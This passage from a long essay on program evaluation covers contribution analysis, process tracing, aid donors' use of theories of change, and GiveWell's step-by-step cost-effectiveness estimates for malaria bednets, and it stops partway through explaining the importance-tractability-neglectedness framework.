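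2. Develop the theory of change, including its assumptions, its risks and other possible influences. The group thinks that its cost study convinced her that the rule would not raise bills much.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link. Did she receive the study? Did her questions at the hearing reflect it?
4. Write the "contribution story", an account of why it is reasonable to think the campaign mattered, and find its weakest points. Perhaps nobody knows what the governor's office told her.
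5. Look for more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the earlier steps if necessary.

Mayne considered a claim reasonable if the theory was plausible, the activities were carried out as planned, the expected results occurred, and other influences were taken into account. Connell and Kubisch had proposed a similar standard for neighbourhood programs. Evaluators can use the method to find where a claim is weak, and sometimes to show that it is false, for example if the commissioner never saw the study, but not to measure how much the campaign contributed. The last step is the riskiest, because an evaluator who keeps revising a story can usually make it fit the evidence.

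### Eliminating rival explanations

Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluator who had written the foreword to *Outcome Mapping*, gave more weight to the alternatives. In 2008 he published an account of his evaluation of a foundation-funded campaign to influence a US Supreme Court ruling. The Court ruled the way the campaign wanted, and Patton examined whether the campaign had influenced the decision.

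He used Michael Scriven's general elimination method. The evaluator lists everything that could have produced the result, works out what traces each cause would have left, and rules out those that don't fit the evidence. The justices might have made up their minds years earlier, followed precedent or a change in public opinion, or been persuaded by legal arguments that would have reached them anyway. Evidence for the campaign's influence would include arguments in the Court's opinion that came from documents the campaign had organised.

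Patton's team interviewed people who knew the campaign and the Court, and studied the legal documents and the ruling. The team concluded that the campaign had contributed significantly to the ruling.

Courts suit this method unusually well because judges publish their reasons, which legislators don't have to do. But the published reasons may not be the real ones, and the justices deliberate in private. The method also requires a complete list of possible causes, since evaluators can't rule out a cause they haven't thought of. Even if they correctly conclude that the campaign contributed to the ruling, the Court might have ruled the same way without it, because the other causes might have been enough.

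### Process tracing

Both methods leave the evaluator to decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Process tracing offers a rule for this. It comes from political science, where researchers often have to explain wars and revolutions that happened only once. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera set out four tests based on how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false.

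Take the explanation that the campaign changed the third commissioner's vote. The alternative is that she would have voted for the rule anyway. The probabilities below are invented:

| Test | Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Odds if found | Odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | She met the campaign's staff twice | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Hoop | She had not promised to support the rule before the campaign began | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
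| Smoking gun | A private memo says the campaign's cost study changed her mind | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | Her complete notes on the vote give the study as her reason | 95% | 2% | × 48 | × 0.05 |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence hardly strengthens or weakens an explanation. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing gives it little support because other explanations may pass too. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence means little, since most people who change their minds leave no written record of it. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the question either way, but evaluators almost never find it.

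The last two columns come from the odds form of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that the campaign changed her vote, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She had made no earlier promise, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475, a probability of about 32%. When the evaluator then finds the memo, the odds rise to 0.475 × 20 = 9.5, a probability of about 90%.

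The conclusion depends on how likely the commissioner was to write such a memo if she had already decided. She might have wanted to look open-minded, or to hide a promise to the governor. If that probability was 10%, the memo multiplies the odds by only 2, and the final probability is about 49%. Evaluators can't look up the 10%. Like the 25% for Nigeria, it is a guess, although about one document rather than a whole country.

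The evaluator also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the commissioner wrote the memo and then told an interviewer the same thing, the interview adds much less than it would on its own. When estimating how likely the memo would be without the campaign, the evaluator should consider not just the weakest rival explanation but also the possible influence of the governor, the turbine manufacturer and the other environmental groups.

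In 2014 Barbara Befani and Mayne proposed combining process tracing with contribution analysis. The theory of change supplies the links to test, and process tracing's four tests show which evidence is worth looking for. An evaluator with a small budget should look for the memo before counting meetings. Writing down the probabilities before the search also makes it harder to revise the story to fit whatever turns up.

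Even a 90% probability applies only to the claim that the campaign changed one vote in one decision. If the commission would have adopted the rule a year later anyway, the campaign's impact was one year of cleaner electricity. The fact that a cost study convinced a commissioner in one state is also little evidence that a similar study will work in another, where the power company has read the first study and can prepare a response.

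Campaigns to prevent something are harder to trace, because the best evidence is often in the opponents' files. If the power company drafted a bill to abolish the rule and then gave up, an internal memo blaming the campaign would be a smoking gun, but few companies would show it to an evaluator.

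## What evaluators learned as donors began to require theories of change, 2009 to 2020

While American evaluators were looking for ways to judge advocacy, aid agencies that had required logframes for decades began to ask for theories of change as well. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) started working with them formally in 2010, then commissioned a review of how other organisations used them. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012) drew on 40 interviews at 25 organisations: nine donors, seven international charities and nine research or training bodies. Vogel concluded that the approach had entered the mainstream of aid work in about five years.

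Two of the reasons she gives are in tension. Donors wanted more evidence of results, especially in areas such as governance, where results are hard to demonstrate. But people in the field were increasingly aware that political and social change is unpredictable. A theory of change could appeal to both groups, because a donor could read it as a forecast of results and a field worker could treat it as permission to talk about politics.

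Many of Vogel's interviewees hoped theory of change would restore the thinking that the logframe was originally meant to encourage. They said the logframe's assumptions column had become a place to put whatever was too hard. For example, a research program's staff might assume that policymakers will read their reports, and treat it as somebody else's problem if they don't. Interviewees also complained of a "missing middle" between a program's immediate results and its long-term goals. Staff at TradeMark East Africa, a trade program with over 100 projects in six countries, found such a gap when they filled in the steps. They had counted on greater awareness of regional integration to lead to action, and realised they would need to do more to make that likely.

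### What donors asked for

DFID made a theory of change part of its "Business Case", the process by which staff designed and commissioned a new program. Its team in the Democratic Republic of Congo was one of the first to try this, for a road-building program. Earlier programs there had built roads without any clear sign that development followed, so the team asked what else had to happen for a road to make people better off. It concluded that after a war, a new road first gives people confidence, but that other work then has to build on that confidence and someone has to maintain the road.

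The team found the exercise daunting because many of the conditions were beyond the program's control, there was little data, and better roads would also increase the timber trade. The team responded by linking the program to DFID's other work in the country and to a UN-managed plan for stabilising the east. It also added continuing research to fill gaps in the data and planned to monitor the harmful effects. The theory of change improved the design, but Vogel's account doesn't cover whether these roads did more for development than the earlier ones.

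In 2011, Irish Aid, the Irish government's aid program, invited charities to apply for funding. Its staff thought the main weakness of applications was that charities weren't clear about what they were trying to achieve. In the first round, Irish Aid deliberately did not ask for a diagram. Applicants had to explain their purpose, what they had learned from past successes and failures, and how changes for the people they served would connect to changes in institutions. They could send documents they already had. Irish Aid asked for detailed tables of results only in the second round, after it had assessed the charities' thinking.

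British charities were developing their own versions of the theory of change. Comic Relief, which funds grants with donations from the public, commissioned a review in 2011 and produced a list of guiding questions, including "How do we know?" CARE International asked staff on 19 peace-building projects to take one activity and complete a sentence about what change it would cause, and why. The staff then looked for evidence to support what they had written.

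### A document or a habit of inquiry

Vogel distinguishes between theory of change as a product, usually a diagram with a written summary, and as a process, in which staff keep questioning their assumptions and checking them against evidence and local people's views. Most of her interviewees thought the process mattered more. The document records only what one group believed at one time, but writing it can reveal hidden disagreements, often at the end of a workshop, when people have to agree on the wording of a diagram.

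The process takes time, and staff at every organisation she consulted had little time for it. Hivos, a Dutch funder, began testing theories of change with its partners in 2007 as a possible alternative to logframes. People liked the workshops but didn't keep up the practice afterwards, because it took too much time and conflicted with what other donors required, and some considered it "a log-frame by another name".

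Vogel's interviewees felt strongly that donors should not make theories of change compulsory, because people would then fill them in just to comply. Most preferred to keep the logframe as the compulsory document for managing performance and leave theory of change as a voluntary aid to thinking. By then, DFID had already built theory of change into its design process.

Another objection is that assumptions are not a theory. 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, criticised Vogel on these grounds for making assumptions the central idea. A well-founded theory rests on evidence gathered over time and can predict what will happen elsewhere. This is a fair criticism, since everyone in a workshop can agree on a false assumption. But many programs have no well-tested theory to borrow, and evaluators can't test a guess until someone has stated it.

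### Theories written for the funder

For *Understanding 'Theory of Change' in International Development*, a London School of Economics paper, Stein and Valters (2012) collected 246 documents and reviewed the 48 that gave guidance on theories of change or discussed them at length. They found no agreed definition, but they identified four purposes: planning, monitoring and evaluation, describing a program to other people, and learning. These overlap in practice but can conflict. Someone who wants to learn should emphasise a theory's weakest link, which someone describing the program to a possible funder has a reason to hide. Stein and Valters attribute the spread of the approach largely to funders' demands, and identify the need to "sell" a theory to a funder as one of the main issues.

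Organisations often reduced their theories to short statements. According to one from CARE International UK, which Stein and Valters quote, constructive engagement among stakeholders on "political economy issues" will improve the flow of information and lead to a shift in policy. The statement leaves out who will talk to whom, what they will learn and which policy will change, so almost any meeting followed by almost any reform would fit it.

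Valters then studied how the Asia Foundation, a charity that works in many of Asia's conflict zones, used the approach. *Theories of Change in International Development* (Valters, 2014) reports that staff often found creating a theory of change helpful because it gave them more freedom to explain and analyse their work. But the resulting theories could be top-down accounts that reflected donors' interests more than the lives of the people the programs affected.

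The following year he set out four principles in *Theories of Change* (2015), a report for the British think tank ODI: focus on process, prioritise learning, be locally led, and "think compass, not map". In an ODI post about the report, *Hang on, do we know what a Theory of Change approach actually is?*, he called donors' results agenda "unrealistic, time-consuming and misleading" and wrote that reinventing tools did not tackle the root of the problem.

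A later study of advocates supports the comparison with a compass. *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change* (Green, 2020), a post by an Oxfam adviser, quotes a paper by Wenny Ho, Margit van Wessel and Peter Tamas about a five-year advocacy program that the Dutch foreign ministry funded. The advocates relied on chance meetings, quick fact-checking and conversations with trusted allies to decide what to do each day, rather than on their theory of change. They used the theory mainly to check for strong reasons not to take an opportunity. They preferred a simple theory, which left them room to act.

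Ho and her colleagues concluded that donors fund applicants whose theory of change is a convincing story about the future, although the ability to write one has little to do with the skills that advocacy requires. If so, a funder who follows Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge the advocate can't do so by reading the theory of change. Green, once an enthusiast, thought the tool was turning into a "logframe on steroids".

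Once a theory of change has secured funding, staff may have little reason to look at it again. Michael Bamberger, an experienced evaluator, said in his comments on Davies (2018), in *Representing Theories of Change*, that agencies he had worked with often had an outside consultant help write the theory at the start. Staff then rarely consulted it until someone was writing the final evaluation, and even more rarely tested and revised it. Gasper had called the same habit with logframes "lock-frame".

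### What an arrow means

Rick Davies, a British consultant who evaluates aid programs, thought that many theories of change would be hard to evaluate even if people did consult them. He examined diagrams that organisations had published online and identified six structural problems. He concentrated on the connections between events because he saw these as the most widespread weakness, with people usually writing something in every box but leaving the arrows unlabelled.

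The rice project from the 1979 logframe guide can illustrate the problem. A diagram of it would have three arrows leading to "farmers grow more rice", one each from the seed and fertiliser system, the training and the credit. These could mean at least three things:

- A farmer needs all three.
- Any one of them is enough.
- Each adds something, whether or not the farmer has the others.

Suppose a farmer gets fertiliser and training but no loan, and his harvest doesn't improve. The first theory predicts this result, which counts against the other two. The manager also needs to know which theory is right in case money runs short. Under the first theory, cutting the credit would waste all the money spent on fertiliser and training, but under the second it would do no harm. An evaluator could compare farmers who had received different combinations of help. Three kinds of help give eight combinations,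 including no help at all. Six kinds would give 64, and some of the groups would probably have too few farmers.

Davies also refers to a more complicated possibility, in which a cause is not sufficient alone but is a necessary part of one combination that produces the outcome, while other combinations would also produce it. Credit could be like this if it does nothing by itself but is needed for seed and training to raise yields, while irrigation would raise yields without any of the three. An evaluator who asked only whether credit worked would get different answers in different villages.

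Plain arrows also don't show how long a step takes, or whether things may get worse first. In Vogel's example, a program to improve a justice system can raise recorded crime at first, because more people report crimes.

A diagram may leave out an arrow altogether. The rice project's planners expected bigger harvests to raise farmers' incomes as long as the price of rice held up. But if 30,000 farmers each grow 50% more rice, they may push the price down themselves, and next season some of them may plant less:

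more rice → lower price → less reason to grow rice → less rice

This is a feedback loop, in which a result affects its own cause. If a diagram had only forward arrows and listed the price as an outside assumption, a manager would know to watch the price but might not realise that the project could be driving it down. Davies (2005) had recommended that aid agencies represent their plans as networks, partly to include such loops.

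Unwanted effects are also easy to omit. Bamberger points to extensive research on the harm, including more domestic violence, that some women suffer after programs increase their economic or political power. Planners could include this risk in their theories of change from the start, but often don't.

But more detail has drawbacks. Stein and Valters cite Green's suggestion that people might throw away a finished diagram in case its complexity scares newcomers. Bamberger doubted that many agencies wanted more refined models. It is probably enough to label the few arrows that people disagree about, or that would change a decision.

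### Simple, complicated and complex programs

How much detail a theory needs depends on the kind of program. In her 2008 article, Patricia Rogers borrowed a distinction from two Canadian health researchers, Sholom Glouberman and Brenda Zimmerman, who compared following a recipe (simple), sending a rocket to the moon (complicated) and raising a child (complex). Rogers applied these terms to aspects of a program, since one program may have all three kinds.

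A simple aspect needs only a single chain, like the one for the apple program, and planners can reuse that chain in many places.

An aspect of a program is complicated if it involves several organisations, several causal routes that must all work together, or different routes for different places. The theory must then show who is responsible for what, which routes depend on one another and where each applies. At TradeMark East Africa, for example, staff drew a separate chain for each project, leading to an intermediate outcome and then to one of four outcomes for the whole program. Drawing up such a theory takes a lot of work, but people with enough expertise can do most of it in advance, as they can for a rocket.

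Complex aspects include feedback loops, tipping points at which a small change has a large effect, and results that nobody can specify beforehand. Chukua Hatua ("Take Action"), an Oxfam program in Tanzania that Vogel describes, tried to help villagers hold officials to account. It started many small experiments, including student councils and a scheme for musicians, and planned to expand whichever did well. When Green visited, he and the program's coordinator identified two other theories that the program already relied on and three more that might suggest new tactics. One of the five was that change often comes from alliances between unlikely partners, such as churches, businesses and sympathetic officials.

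A theory for a program like this can state the general route, how staff will choose which experiments to continue, and when they will revise the theory, but it can't list the program's outcomes in order. Staff may call a program complex to avoid being wrong about anything. They can guard against this by deciding before each experiment starts how long it will run and what would make them stop it.

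### Do programs with a theory of change do better?

In 2012, Vogel wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether theories of change were bringing the expected benefits. Most of her interviewees found the approach energising, but she had identified their organisations through an email survey, recommendations and people who put themselves forward, so she probably heard more from enthusiasts than from people who had tried it and given up. In *Six key findings on the use of theories of change in international development* (2014), Valters still saw a "critical gap" in understanding of what the approach actually did. The advocates in the Dutch program said their theory helped them balance individual freedom with shared goals and take stock together from time to time. These accounts describe how the tool affected its users' work, but they don't establish that the work achieved more.

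Researchers have studied evaluations more systematically. Coryn and colleagues examined 45 theory-driven evaluations published between 1990 and 2009 to see how closely evaluators followed the approach's leading theorists and to test the claims of its critics and supporters. A later review, which one of its researchers described on AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, covered 131 published evaluations to find out how evaluators develop program theories and whether they draw on social science. These questions are about evaluators' practice, and an evaluator can follow every principle of theory-driven evaluation and still find that the program failed.

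Comparing programs that have a theory of change with programs that don't would be misleading, because well-run organisations may be more likely both to write a good theory and to succeed without one. A donor could get a better test by randomly choosing which of its new job-training grantees get help developing a theory of change, then comparing how many trainees find work. This test would be much harder for advocacy, where each grant has a different goal and success is rare.

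Without much evidence of that kind, evaluators rely mainly on experience. For their 2024 volume, Koleros and colleagues asked practitioners and experts how they used theories of change, where the limits were and what needed to change. They concluded that the approach had long been valuable for planning and evaluation, although people who use it in their work are likely to think so. In a 2023 article on large research programs, Chapman and colleagues had already called the approach "almost ubiquitous".

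Complaints about theories of change had spread along with their use. English universities adopted them as their regulator put more emphasis on evaluation, and *From thinking to ticking* (Wong, 2025) warns that a theory of change can become something to fill in, with vague mechanisms and unexamined assumptions. Vogel returned to the subject after debates hosted by the UK Evaluation Society and the British foreign ministry, which had absorbed DFID. *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change* (Vogel, Wood and Aston, 2026) describes theories of change as "at a crossroads", with more people using them and more people questioning their value. It suggests that the tool has fallen short because people misunderstand it, misuse it and lack imagination about what it could be.

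Some organisations lack the time and skill to use a theory of change well, as Gasper said of the logframe. Vogel and colleagues partly address this by explaining how to apply their principles when resources are tight. But even with more time and money, applicants would still have a reason to sound certain when a grant depends on it.

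## Charity evaluation in effective altruism, 2007 to 2026

GiveWell, an American organisation that has recommended charities to donors since 2007, develops the theory of change itself instead of leaving it to the applicant. Its researchers work out how a program should help people, put a number on each step and publish the result, including their doubts. GiveWell seems to have arrived at this approach without much help from the evaluators and foundations that had used theories of change for years.

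### Borrowed or reinvented

GiveWell could have borrowed the idea from the Hewlett Foundation, where Brest's staff were calculating expected returns. Hewlett became GiveWell's first foundation funder in 2008 and went on giving it about $100,000 in most years. In *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett’s Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative* (2014), GiveWell's staff wrote that the first grant was crucial because hardly anyone had heard of them and they weren't sure they could keep going. The money came from a program that aimed, by 2015, to have good information about charities' performance influence a tenth of all individual donations in the United States, or $20 billion.

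GiveWell took the money but disagreed with the plan. It thought the 10% target was unrealistic and unnecessary, and preferred to serve a small, enthusiastic audience rather than the average donor. Hewlett's program officer encouraged it to build a data feed that other websites could use, but GiveWell never did, and Hewlett didn't insist. When Hewlett ended the program because it would miss the target, GiveWell argued that the program had been a reasonable success, since GiveWell's own influence on donations would probably justify the entire $12 million cost. GiveWell was not a neutral judge, but it was right that numerical goals suit fields with strong data and a clear course, and that Hewlett had set this one too early.

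GiveWell's *True Experts?* (2007) gave the label "philanthropy expert" very little weight and found no strong reason to think foundations were generally good at anything. An early post by Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, instead recommended the Poverty Action Lab, now J-PAL, a network of economists who test social programs in randomized trials.

Two years later, GiveWell's *“Did it happen?” and “did it work?”* (2009) divided a charity's work into carrying out a project and improving people's lives. This is close to the evaluators' distinction between outputs and outcomes, though the post uses neither term. It argues that donors worry too much about whether a charity will steal or waste their money, when many failed programs were competently run but didn't help anyone. Informal spot checks can mostly settle whether a project was carried out, but finding out whether it improved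 lives requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Trials had already shown that nets and vaccines work in poor countries, so for those programs it became more important to check that the project was carried out.

GiveWell may also have had less use for a planning tool. Karnofsky's *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012) describes its approach up to 2011 as passive, meaning that it looked for the best existing organisations and supported them with no strings attached. That put it in roughly the position of Scriven's car buyer, who doesn't need to design an engine. These posts fit parallel invention better than borrowing, though they can't rule out that the founders had come across a logic model. GiveWell did eventually adopt the vocabulary, and by November 2025 its *GiveDirectly* was using "theory of change" to explain why cash might help a village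 more if it arrives with a new bridge.

The borrowing is easy to document at Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities and has since renamed itself Ambitious Impact. Its 2023 guide, *Nailing the basics*, takes its model example from a lecture at a 2017 J-PAL course in Delhi. Its training for researchers assigns Vogel's 2012 review, quotes Rogers, and repeats the four purposes of a theory of change that Stein and Valters identified. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, then adopted the guide's text as its entry on theories of change, replacing an earlier definition that mentioned backward mapping and backchaining. Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates global health charities, also draws theory of change diagrams and cautions that they are simplified models of its own beliefs.

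### The blueprint

Charity Entrepreneurship's guide compares a theory of change to a builder's blueprint. A funder shouldn't back a charity without one, just as nobody would hire a builder who had no plan for the house. The guide argues that charities need such a plan more than businesses do, because a business with a bad idea soon runs out of customers, while an ineffective charity can keep operating for years.

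One of its bad examples is an imaginary research charity:

review literature → find useful insights → publish them

The charity might produce widely cited papers and still make no difference to anyone. The guide prefers a diagram that the Happier Lives Institute published in 2019, after going through one of Charity Entrepreneurship's programs. This diagram continues past publication to money moved, new projects and, finally, happier lives. But even it leaves out the hard part, which is that an organisation that receives the research has to understand it, value it and use it to change what it does.

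The model example in J-PAL's guide is an immunization program in India that keeps vaccination camps reliably open and rewards families who bring their children. The guide praises the example mainly because every step can be measured. Someone can visit a camp to check that it is open, count the children who come and the number who return for boosters, and ask parents whether they trust the staff. The guide says this clarity allowed J-PAL to estimate the program's cost-effectiveness, but that gives the diagram too much credit, because counting children at a camp doesn't show how many would have been vaccinated anyway.

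The guide's more useful claim is that a theory of change can serve as the blueprint for a cost-effectiveness estimate. The estimate takes its costs from the activities and an effect size or a probability from each later step. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a similar practice at a much larger funder, where staff base some estimates on a grantee's theory of change and how likely they think it is to succeed. Writing the theory of change first matters because the estimate will omit any step that nobody has written down.

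Charity Entrepreneurship admits that it had no theory of change on its website until the day it published the guide, although it had been teaching other people to write them. One of its staff added in the comments that the organization still had none for its grantmaking. When it wrote one for its training program, it found that several pieces of evidence that the program worked, such as its charities' success in raising money, assumed that funders always choose well.

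### From dollars to deaths averted

GiveWell's estimates for insecticide-treated bednets show what the blueprint looks like once someone has filled in the numbers. The Against Malaria Foundation buys the nets, and national malaria programs hand them out in mass campaigns. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the first few links for Uganda:

1. A net costs $4.25 to buy and deliver.
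2. People use 63% of the nets, so a net in use costs about $6.75.
3. On average 1.8 people sleep under each one, which makes about $3.75 per person.
4. About 17% of those people are children under five, who are the most likely to die of malaria. The cost per young child is therefore about $22.

The distributor doesn't control the second link, and the 63% was a rough estimate that GiveWell had not checked against recent independent surveys.

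GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, the page for a $96 million grant of December 2024, carries the chain through to deaths, with Nigeria as the example. The ranges are GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentiles, which in its 2023 report reflected how unsure its staff felt. The last column follows $1 million down the chain:

| Link | Best guess | Range | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child under five gets a net and sleeps under it | $20.20 per child | $15.15 to $25.25 | 49,500 children |
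| The child would not have had a net anyway | 78% | 70% to 86% | 38,500 children |
| The net goes on giving protection | 1.2 years | 0.8 to 1.5 years | 46,000 years of protection |
| Malaria would have killed the child | 0.68% a year | 0.34% to 1.02% | 310 deaths |
| The net prevents the death | 55% | 44% to 66% | 170 deaths averted |

That is about $5,875 per young child's death averted. A critic can dispute one link in this calculation and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with Hewlett's single figure of 25% for its corruption plan. If nets last only 0.8 years, for example, the deaths averted fall by a third.

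The fourth link matters most. Varying it across its range, with everything else unchanged, takes the grant from 7 to 22 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark of giving cash to poor households. The charity can also do least about this link. Countries with a lot of malaria keep poor records of why people die, so GiveWell relies on models that disagree with one another for reasons it says it doesn't deeply understand. In its 2023 report, GiveWell assumed that for every death the models attribute to malaria, malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths from other causes, and called this a highly uncertain best guess.

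$1 million would avert about 33 deaths if all five links came out at the pessimistic end, and about 570 if they all came out at the optimistic end. Neither extreme is likely if the errors are unrelated.

### The adjustments

To compare nets with other programs, GiveWell converts averted deaths into units of value. One unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year, and averting a young child's death counts as 116 units. Counting only those deaths, the Nigerian nets are 6 times as good as cash, below the 8 times that GiveWell then required of its top charities.

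The rest of the case comes from other benefits and adjustments. Young children's deaths make up only half of the benefits in the model. Deaths of older children and adults make up 20%, and higher earnings later in life make up 30%, so counting everything doubles the 6 to 12. GiveWell then adds 53% for further benefits and drawbacks, takes off 4% for doubts about the grantee, and takes off 15% because its money may replace money from someone else:

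12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85 ≈ 15

The cost per life saved comes to about $4,300, lower than the $5,875 probably because it includes older people.

The 30% for earnings has the weakest support. It comes from two studies which found that people earned more as adults if malaria had been eradicated where they grew up. GiveWell thinks that malaria may disrupt a sensitive period of childhood, but its estimate links fewer infections directly to higher pay without measuring what happens in between. GiveWell cuts the estimate by 70% because of doubts about the studies, and still says it is "nervous" that so much of the benefit depends on them. As a check, it compares the result with other child health programs that it believes raise later income, such as deworming. That is some reassurance, but if researchers don't understand how either program raises income, the two estimates could easily be wrong in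 the same way.

The 15% for other funders is better supported than the share of the credit that Hewlett gave itself, because GiveWell asks those funders and the national malaria programs what would happen without its money. Their answers sometimes show that a grant's effect differs from its stated purpose. The Nigerian grant, for example, is meant to buy nets for four of the ten states that the US President's Malaria Initiative supports. But GiveWell thinks that without the grant the initiative would run campaigns less often in all ten, so the real effect is to shorten the gap between campaigns from roughly 48–55 months to 40.

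Such answers can go out of date quickly. GiveWell made its estimate before the American government cut funding for USAID and the President's Malaria Initiative in 2025. The same grant set aside about $10 million for nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nobody had yet agreed to pay for delivery. GiveWell had noticed this gap and made that part of the grant conditional on someone paying for delivery. In August 2025 GiveWell provided $9.6 million for it.

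### Carrying a trial to another country

The last link in the table, the 55%, starts from a review of 23 randomized trials of nets. This is far more evidence than any link in the Nigerian corruption plan had, but the trials took place elsewhere. Like Weiss, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright warn that a program may have succeeded in one place because of conditions that the next place lacks.

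Gasper's answer for iodine, that the body responds in much the same way everywhere, only partly applies to nets. An intact net stops mosquitoes from biting through it in any country. But mosquitoes have become more resistant to the main insecticide since the trials, and GiveWell's 2023 report lowered its estimate of the nets' effect by 5% to 30% to account for this, depending on the place and the type of net. The report also used local figures for malaria deaths and for how many people would have nets anyway.

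These corrections deal with the differences that GiveWell knows about. In Congo, monitoring by the Against Malaria Foundation and the American initiative showed that nets were wearing out faster than expected. GiveWell staff said in an April 2026 podcast that they still didn't know why. People had suggested badly built houses, rainstorms and insects, but one of the researchers had found almost no evidence for such causes in survey data. This supports Deaton and Cartwright, because nothing in the trials indicated that nets would wear out faster there. It also shows that a funder can sometimes correct for a local condition without understanding it, as long as someone keeps measuring its effects.

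In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, published with its largest grant ever, GiveWell acknowledges that a program often doesn't have precisely the same effect in another location. The grant will pay for about 92 million nets and should avert about 67,000 deaths. GiveWell thinks half of the nets would otherwise go undistributed. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that began as part of GiveWell, is providing $212 million of the money.

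Before GiveWell agreed to the grant, researchers used a large household survey to test whether earlier campaigns had saved lives in Congo itself. The campaigns had reached different provinces at different times, so the researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before one. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, mortality was 16% lower, or 1.3 percentage points, among children born in the year after a campaign. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14%.

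The match is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so the data are compatible with a much larger effect or with none. A combined test of all the groups born after campaigns gave a clearer result. The analysis covers only rural areas with above-average conditions for malaria. In the April podcast, staff had put the reduction at about a quarter. An outside researcher has tried to replicate the work, and GiveWell is reviewing the results. For now, the 23 trials remain the most important evidence, and the Congo study mainly makes it less likely that something has gone badly wrong there.

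In the same survey, more than 80% of babies under one slept under a net soon after a campaign, but about 50% did after two years and about 20% after three. GiveWell therefore decided to pay for campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five of the provinces with the most malaria.

### Checking the chain afterwards

For most of its history, GiveWell put much more work into predicting results than into checking them. It has recently begun to publish "lookbacks", in which researchers compare what they expected from a grant with what they now think happened. Its staff discussed four of them in the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

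The charity Evidence Action has a program that puts chlorine dispensers beside the wells and taps where people collect water. It installed about as many as planned. GiveWell had expected about half of the people to use them, but the true figure was closer to a sixth. Users have to add chlorine each time they fill a container, and GiveWell suspects that few keep up the habit, though it has no satisfying explanation for the low use.

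Use of the dispensers was a measurable step, and Evidence Action had been measuring it, but its field staff had departed from the written procedure, probably in how they chose households and read the chlorine tests. Three or four such biases multiplied together made use look much higher than it was. GiveWell found out only because another study it was funding in Kenya happened to cover some of the same areas. *Nailing the basics* is right that measurable steps are an advantage, but only if someone other than the charity occasionally repeats the measurements. The case also counts against the guide's view, given in a footnote, that the distinction between outputs and outcomes is unimportant. A funder who saw only the number of dispensers installed, which is an output, would have thought the program was on track.

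Another lookback covered New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring their children for routine vaccinations, much like the rewards in the Indian example. GiveWell had predicted that a $17 million grant would avert about 4,000 deaths and now thinks it averted about 8,000, mainly because the program cost about half the expected $40 per child. Growth had spread its fixed costs over more families, the charity had found savings, and the Nigerian currency had fallen, so each dollar bought more. Nobody measured deaths, so the new total still depends on the same assumptions about how far payments raise vaccination and how far vaccination saves lives, which are based partly on an older trial of the program. GiveWell checked the costs thoroughly in the lookback but left its assumption about how far vaccination saves lives unchanged.

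GiveWell had the most trouble tracing its own effect in Tanzania, where it paid the organisation Results for Development to help the government keep clinics supplied with amoxicillin, which treats pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. The government already wanted to improve the supply, so it might have done so without help. As a rough substitute for a control group, researchers looked at medicines the grant didn't cover. Supplies of those had also grown, but more slowly, which suggests that the grant helped but doesn't show by how much.

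Adam Salisbury, who led that review, went to Tanzania and asked officials what the organisation had done for them. They said it had rebuilt their demand forecasting model, because the old one had led them to buy too little of the drug. It had also helped them forecast demand for bednets and HIV drugs, which nobody had planned when GiveWell made the grant. Salisbury concluded that GiveWell should try "not to overanchor to very specific and linear theories of change" when it funds this kind of work, because governments often change their priorities. He would now put more weight on whether a grantee has worked with the government before and whether officials recommend it. This is similar to Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge the advocate.

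## Choosing causes whose results cannot be measured, 2013 to 2026

A researcher can test a household's water for chlorine, but no similar test can show whether a donor was right to give to clean water instead of prison reform, farm animals or climate policy. Around 2013 Karnofsky worked out a way to compare whole causes, as part of the GiveWell project that later became Open Philanthropy. He looked for causes that were important, tractable (meaning people could make progress on them) and neglected by other funders. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, later expressed the three criteria as a formula that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had developed in late 2014.

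### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The formula defines each criterion as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In the product of the three factors, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar.

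Here are two invented diseases:

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years that a full solution would save | 1 million | 10 million |
| Importance | 10,000 years per 1% solved | 100,000 years per 1% solved |
| Tractability | 0.2% solved per 1% more money | 0.2% solved per 1% more money |
| Current spending | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Neglectedness | 1% more money per $500,000 | 1% more money per $50 million |
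| Cost of a healthy year | $250 | $2,500 |

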